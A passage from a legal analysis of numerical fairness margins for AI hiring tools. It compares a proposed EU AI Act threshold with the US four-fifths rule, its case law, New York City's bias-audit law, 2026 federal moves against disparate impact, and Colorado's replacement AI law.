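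Meding warns that harmonised standards can produce a false sense of safety. If the Act requires tests for discrimination only on a system's input data, a standard need not require tests on its outputs. An employer that sees the CE mark on a hiring tool might think someone has checked it for unlawful discrimination, when the provider has only declared that it followed the Act.

Compliance would still matter as evidence. The provider's file could help the employer justify a gap, but it could also help the applicant, because Mittelstadt expects equality bodies to use providers' bias tests to judge whether a prima facie case exists. A judge would probably give a breach of the margin a lot of weight even if the Act attached no presumption to it.

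### Closing the gap by adjusting scores

A provider outside the margin could also risk breaking equality law by the way it corrects its tool. The tool that selects 320 of 1,000 men and 120 of 500 women has a ratio of 0.75. If there are exactly 440 places, the provider has to move six of them from men to women to raise the ratio to 0.80. It could do this by setting the pass mark at 71 for men and 69 for women. A man and a woman who both scored 70 would then get different results because of their sex, which looks like direct discrimination against the man.

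Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, examine whether such a correction could be lawful as positive action, which means measures that help a disadvantaged group overcome past or existing disadvantages. EU law allows member states to permit positive action but generally doesn't require it. The Court readily accepts outreach and training, but is strict about preferences in hiring and promotion:

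| Case | The employer's rule | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Kalanke (1995) | Prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are underrepresented | Unlawful, because the priority was "absolute and unconditional" |
| Marschall (1997) | The same preference, unless reasons specific to the man tilt the balance in his favour | Lawful |
| Abrahamsson (2000) | Allow a sufficiently qualified woman to be chosen over a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

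An employer may therefore use sex to decide between equally qualified candidates, but has to consider each person individually and can't make the preference automatic. Separate pass marks would normally fail both requirements. Weerts and colleagues use the term "hidden" quotas for fairness methods that force equal selection rates on groups with different base rates, even if the provider never sets separate pass marks. That would cover much of what a provider might do to meet a margin.

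A small correction has a better chance of being lawful than a large one, because the six men who lose their places and the six women who gain them may have almost the same scores. Weerts and colleagues suggest that a tool could treat candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and prefer the underrepresented group within that range. Someone would still have to look at each candidate and be able to overrule the preference, which is feasible for 12 people but much less so for thousands of applications. A judge might also find it hard to tell whether scores of 0.90 and 0.92 show equal qualifications.

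The argument so far assumes that the original scores were fair, which Weerts and colleagues say is often wrong. If past managers underrated women and the tool learned from their ratings, a woman with a score of 69 may be as good as a man with 71. Correcting the error would then prevent discrimination against her instead of giving her an advantage. They also argue that fixing a tool that is less accurate for one group should count as preventing discrimination.

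The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view in 2023. The dating app Breeze asked whether changing its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others would be preferential treatment. The Institute answered that it would not, and that Breeze had to act against the disadvantage these users faced. The opinion is encouraging for providers, but it does not bind the European Court of Justice, and the case did not involve choosing the best-qualified candidate for a job.

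Weerts and colleagues regard only some corrections as prevention. A method that equalises selection rates can't identify which women the old ratings harmed, and it assumes that bias explains the whole gap. If part of the gap comes from real differences in qualifications, the method may overcorrect and become positive action. They prefer to correct the source of the error, for example by training the tool on a better measure of performance. Adding points to every woman's score would be risky even if it made predictions more accurate. They cite Test-Achats, in which the Court did not let insurers use sex as a stand-in for other risk factors.

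The safest way to meet a margin is therefore to change the criteria for everyone. A provider that removes an irrelevant penalty for career breaks can raise the women's selection rate while still giving a man and a woman with the same record the same score. If the remaining gap comes from an engineering degree that the job requires, the provider may have no such change to make. If the law banned tools below 0.80 instead of creating a rebuttable presumption, that provider would have to abandon the product or risk unlawfully favouring women.

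### Where the figure could sit

Most of these effects depend on where the legislature puts the figure:

| Place | Who sets it | Effect under the AI Act | Effect in a discrimination case |
|---|---|---|---|
| An article | Parliament and Council | Binding | Can shift the burden of proof if the article provides for it |
| An annex | Parliament and Council at first; the Commission can update it if an article allows | Binding | The same, if an article provides for it |
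| Common specifications | Commission, with a committee of member states | Presumption of compliance; a provider may use an equivalent solution | Evidence |
| Guidelines | Commission | Not binding | Evidence, probably with less weight |

The Act already contains a numerical presumption for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations to train it. The developer then has extra duties, including risk assessment, but can argue that the model does not present systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

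This is a good precedent for putting a number in an article and letting the Commission adjust it. A fairness margin could start at 0.80, and the Commission could move it between 0.75 and 0.90 as evidence accumulates. The legislature would have to make the main choice itself, because under the treaties it can't delegate the essential elements of a law.

Article 51 is a poor precedent for a safe harbour, however. As Mittelstadt notes, the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk independently of the computing threshold, so a model trained with fewer than $10^{25}$ operations may still face the extra duties. If a fairness margin worked the same way, a ratio below 0.80 would create a presumption of discrimination, but a ratio above it would not rule out discrimination.

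A hiring tool's ratio is also less stable than the amount of computing used to train a model. The ratio changes from one employer to the next, and chance alone can move it across the margin. The amount of computing is the same whoever uses the model, and a small counting error rarely matters when models can differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Crossing the computing threshold also adds regulatory duties for a developer, whereas crossing a fairness margin could decide a lawsuit between an employer and an applicant.

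### The treaty basis

Every EU law needs a basis in the treaties. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows common rules for the internal market. The Parliament and the Council adopt such rules together, and the Council can decide by qualified majority. Deman reports that some scholars doubt whether Article 114 can support a law that seems to be mainly about fundamental rights.

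A duty for providers to measure the ratio, or a ban on selling tools below 0.80, would fit Article 114 fairly well. If France required 0.80 and Germany 0.90, a provider would face two sets of product rules, the kind of obstacle Article 114 is meant to remove. A rule that changed the burden of proof in every discrimination case against an employer would look much more like equality law. The Commission based its proposed AI Liability Directive on Article 114, but it withdrew the proposal, so the Court will not rule on that choice.

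The usual legal basis for EU equality law is Article 19 TFEU. Its forerunner, Article 13 of the EC Treaty, was the basis for the directives on race and insurance premiums. Article 19 requires the agreement of every government in the Council and the consent of the Parliament, so a single member state could block a fairness margin proposed under it. A 2008 Commission proposal to extend protection against discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation beyond the workplace went well over a decade without winning the governments' unanimous agreement.

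For sex discrimination at work, Article 157(3) TFEU offers an easier route, because the Council can decide by qualified majority. The EU has already used it to adopt the Women on Boards Directive of 2022, which includes a 40% target for women among directors of listed companies. Weerts and colleagues cite the directive as a model for more active duties. A margin on this basis could cover men and women in hiring, but ethnic origin, age and disability would need another legal basis.

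## What numerical rules have done in the United States

The 0.80 ratio comes from the United States, where federal agencies have used it to judge hiring since 1978. American courts have had decades to decide what it proves, and software makers have built products around it. Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to withdraw the guidelines that contain the ratio.

### The four-fifths rule

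Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court applied it to an employer that required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more black workers than white ones, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. The Court held that such requirements can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. American lawyers call this disparate impact, which closely resembles indirect discrimination in EU law.

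The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion, sets out how a disparate-impact case has worked since Congress amended the law in 1991. The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

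Title VII does not specify how large an impact has to be. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule (29 C.F.R. § 1607.4(D), 2024). If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. If it is higher, they generally don't. The tool that selects 30% of men and 24% of women would just pass.

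According to Dan Biddle, an American consultant on employment testing, a committee advising California's fair employment agency chose 80% in the early 1970s as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.80 can still be evidence of adverse impact if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Suppose a retailer selects 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,550 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.85, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and another 450 women would have been selected at the men's rate. A small gap can also count as evidence if the employer discouraged one group from applying, since the ratio includes only people who applied.

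A ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, because one more hire could change the result. The agencies can then look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere. They may also disregard a low ratio if a special recruitment drive brought in an unusual mix of candidates. If an employer keeps no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact when a group is underrepresented in its workforce.

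The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines describe the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for drawing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination. A ratio of 0.75 does not by itself mean that an employer has broken the law. Under the Guidelines, the employer has to validate its procedure, which means showing that the procedure measures something the job requires, for example by comparing applicants' test scores with their later performance.

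An employer whose procedure has no adverse impact does not need a validation study. This spares many employers the expense, but it also weakens the check on useless tools. A program that picked applicants at random would be worthless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates, but in a large sample its ratio would be close to 1.00, so the employer would not have to validate it.

### Numbers in court

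Under the Guidelines, the agencies usually do not examine the individual steps of a selection process if its final result shows no adverse impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not use the final result as a defence in court. Winnie Teal and three other black employees of the state of Connecticut had failed a written test for promotion to supervisor. After they sued, the state promoted a larger share of the black candidates than of the white ones.

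| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The Court ruled five to four for the employees. Title VII protects each person's chance to compete on criteria that matter for the job, so promoting other black employees did not make up for a test that had unfairly excluded these four. The dissenting judges replied that disparate impact is a claim about groups, and that the group had done well. The decision matters for screening software because it is usually used early in hiring. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.68 can't defend it by pointing to generous decisions at the interview stage.

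Clara Watson, a black bank teller in Texas, applied for promotion four times and lost to a white candidate each time. The bank used no test and left the choice to its supervisors. *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) established that disparate impact law also covers such subjective decisions. Justice O'Connor wrote that the Court had never framed its standard as a "rigid mathematical formula", a phrase that Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues later borrowed, and that a disparity must be large enough to suggest that the practice caused it. She added in a footnote that the four-fifths rule had been only a rule of thumb for the courts. Only three other justices joined this part of her opinion, but lower courts have often followed it.

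Many of those courts consider statistical significance instead of the ratio, or alongside it. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. About 98.7% of black officers and 99.7% of white officers passed, so the ratio was 0.99. But black officers failed more than four times as often, and the gap was statistically significant. A federal appeals court held that this gap was enough for the first step of the case. Under a strict limit of 0.80, the case would have failed at that step.

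An employer is not entitled to discard test results just because the ratio is low, either. In 2003 the city of New Haven tested firefighters for promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates, which gives ratios of 0.54 and 0.34. Fearing a lawsuit from the minority candidates, the city threw out the results. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city.

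In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the candidates who had passed. It accepted that the pass rates fell well below the 80% standard and were enough for the first step of a disparate impact case. But to discard the results because of the candidates' race, the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost such a case. It had little evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused a better alternative, so discarding the results was discrimination against those who had passed.

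The Court left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test. That should help software providers, who can change a model's criteria before anyone applies. But since 1991 Title VII has also banned adjusting test scores, or using different pass marks, because of race or sex. A provider that wants to raise its ratio therefore faces much the same restriction in the United States as in Europe.

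### The ratio as a design target

Software makers have often treated the rule of thumb as a specification. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2020) examined what 18 vendors of hiring assessments disclosed about their products. Several of those that explained how they dealt with bias referred to the four-fifths rule. One method was to train a model, calculate the ratio, remove the features that contributed most to the gap and retrain. Raghavan and colleagues warned that a model can pass the four-fifths rule and still predict performance much less accurately for one group. Their evidence came from the vendors' public statements, so it doesn't show how well the products worked.

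Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) examined one such product in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Pymetrics, an American company, asked applicants to play short computer games and compared their results with those of an employer's successful staff. Before releasing a model, Pymetrics tested it on people whose sex and ethnicity the company knew, to make sure the model met the four-fifths rule. Researchers at Northeastern University obtained the source code and data, and found that Pymetrics carried out the tests it claimed to.

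Pymetrics paid for the audit and employed four of the eight authors, which limited its independence. The audit also did not investigate whether the games identified good employees. The company's own standard did not require an answer to that question, but an employer with a ratio below 0.80 would have to answer it in court.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticise the whole practice in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, arguing that computer scientists took one part of disparate impact law, turned it into a metric with the same name and built it into popular fairness toolkits. An investigator uses 0.80 to decide whether to look more closely, while a developer who uses the toolkit may take the same number as permission to sell the model. The metric also leaves out the later steps of the legal test, which cover whether a practice is justified and whether there are alternatives.

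The EEOC tried to correct this impression in its guidance document *Title VII and AI* (2023). It warned employers that meeting the four-fifths rule might not be enough to show that a tool was lawful, and that they could be responsible for tools a vendor had designed. The EEOC removed the document from its website in January 2025.

The American experience supports the worry that providers would reduce disparities only as far as a European margin required. Vendors adopted the four-fifths rule as a design target even though no law required them to meet it, and they would probably be more likely to design to a figure in the AI Act if meeting it gave them a presumption of compliance. This would still help applicants somewhat, because a vendor that rejects every model below 0.80 removes the largest gaps, at least in its own test data.

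### New York City's published ratios

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers to publish ratios but does not require any particular result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audit must include selection rates and "impact ratios," which are the ratios used in the four-fifths rule, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

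Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 540 of 1,000 men and 210 of 500 women score above it, the rates are 54% and 42%, and the impact ratio is 0.78. The ratio could be much lower at an employer that interviews only the top tenth.

The law also leaves important choices to auditors. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the law doesn't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process around it, or how to interpret the evidence. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say they encountered problems including the data requirements, the choice of groups and the reliability of the data. Their company sells software for these audits,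 so they have an interest in more thorough rules, but also direct experience with the existing ones.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3%). This is consistent with an earlier count by Groves and colleagues, cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

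The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have concluded that the law does not cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

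Nearly all the audits that researchers found showed impact ratios above 0.80. This could mean that most tools are fairly balanced, or that employers with worse figures decided the law did not apply to them, since a published ratio of 0.60 would be useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue. Eighteen reports from employers that chose to publish are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

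The New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, published an audit of Local Law 144's enforcement in December 2025. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of problems with how the department handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement* adds that the department made little effort to look for breaches itself and reviewed published audits inadequately. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

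Checking whether an audit is on a website is easier than checking whether the ratio in it is right. A required minimum ratio would not have solved New York's main problem, because an employer that can decide the law doesn't cover its tool can avoid the minimum as easily as it can avoid a duty to publish.

### Federal agencies turn against disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 (Clark Hill, *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines*, 2026), which directed federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its Guidelines were unconstitutional.

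The Office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that may be liable for those effects, whatever its intentions, has a reason to adjust its decisions by race until the numbers look acceptable. The US Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office concludes that the government can't pressure employers into doing so either. Its main example is New Haven's discarded exam.

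The opinion accepts some disparate impact claims as constitutional, and the Office wants to keep them as a way of detecting practices that were probably intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and the Office would presume that aptitude tests, for example, are related to the job. A claimant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and that an alternative would work equally well without costing more. It would be very hard for a rejected applicant to prove this about a model she has never seen.

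The opinion does not mention the four-fifths rule. Its main objection is to the Guidelines' validation requirements, which list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation depending on the type of study. The Office considers these requirements far stricter than Title VII and thinks employers will prefer adjusting their results by race to meeting them. The argument would be stronger against a law that banned tools with a selection ratio below 0.80, because the Guidelines let an employer keep a validated test whatever its ratio.

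Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that disparate impact law is right to judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can explain. This is a good reply for software, because a model can learn to penalise women without anyone intending it. Looking for probable intent makes some sense when managers write the test.

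The opinion has changed less than its conclusion suggests. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that it is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Title VII has not changed, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) confirms that people can still bring their own claims under federal or state law.

The Guidelines were still in force in October 2026, but the EEOC wants to rescind them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. By 20 October the proposal had only reached White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission by the EEOC would not automatically bind the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines. The federal personnel office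 has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that this rule took effect on 31 July and has limited consequences for private employers.

Federal offices are moving in different directions. In June the White House's regulatory review office extended the authority to collect data under the Guidelines until 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. A month later the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger companies count their workers by sex, race and job category. The agency had required these reports since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports cover employees, not applicants, so investigators cannot calculate a selection-rate ratio from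 them, but can use them to decide where to look for one.

### Colorado's replacement law

Some states have continued to regulate AI in hiring, though Colorado has moved away from a general duty to prevent discrimination. Its 2024 law, which never took effect, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan describes it as narrower than the 2024 law.

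The new duties are about informing people and letting them challenge decisions, and none of them involves a minimum ratio. According to a Chinese-language news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, an employer must tell applicants before it uses an automated tool for an important decision. If the result goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. Applicants can correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review.

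If a tool leads to a discrimination case under existing state law, the developer and the deployer share liability according to their fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. The 2023 suggestion left open how provider and employer would share responsibility. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties the new law creates, and until 2030 companies usually have 60 days to correct a breach.

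Those duties apply only to tools that "materially influence" a decision, and much of the dispute over the implementing rules concerns that phrase. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow its draft presumption about when a tool has such influence and to allow at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state suspended enforcement after the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, so the start date may change.

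### What carries over to Europe

American law supports using a ratio to start an inquiry more than using it to end one. The four-fifths rule can prompt an agency to investigate, but *Teal* and *Jones* show that an employer may lose even when a ratio satisfies the rule. A European presumption against tools below the margin would resemble the agency's use of the rule. The safe harbour in the 2023 suggestion would give a ratio above 0.80 a protection that American courts have never given it.

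The constitutional objection does not apply in the EU, because the Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly allows measures that give specific advantages to the underrepresented sex, and the equality directives explicitly prohibit indirect discrimination. But the incentive behind the objection exists in Europe too. A provider that has to reach 0.80 may be tempted to adjust scores by sex, which EU law rarely permits.

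American employers also have records that most European ones lack. Under the Guidelines, employers should keep data on applicants' sex, race and ethnic group, and agencies may draw conclusions if they don't. Without a similar duty to keep records, the same margin in the EU would work mainly for sex and age.

New York's problem with coverage is a closer parallel. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a provider can conclude that a system for a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion, and the exception never covers systems that profile people, as tools for ranking applicants normally do. A European employer would therefore find it harder than a New York one to decide that the rules do not apply, if an authority checks.

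The rules also differ in how easily a government can remove them. The four-fifths rule lasted through many changes of government, but because it appears only in agency guidelines, the EEOC can try to withdraw it without a vote in Congress. The European Commission could similarly withdraw a figure from its own guidelines, but removing one from an article of the AI Act would take a vote of the Parliament and the Council.
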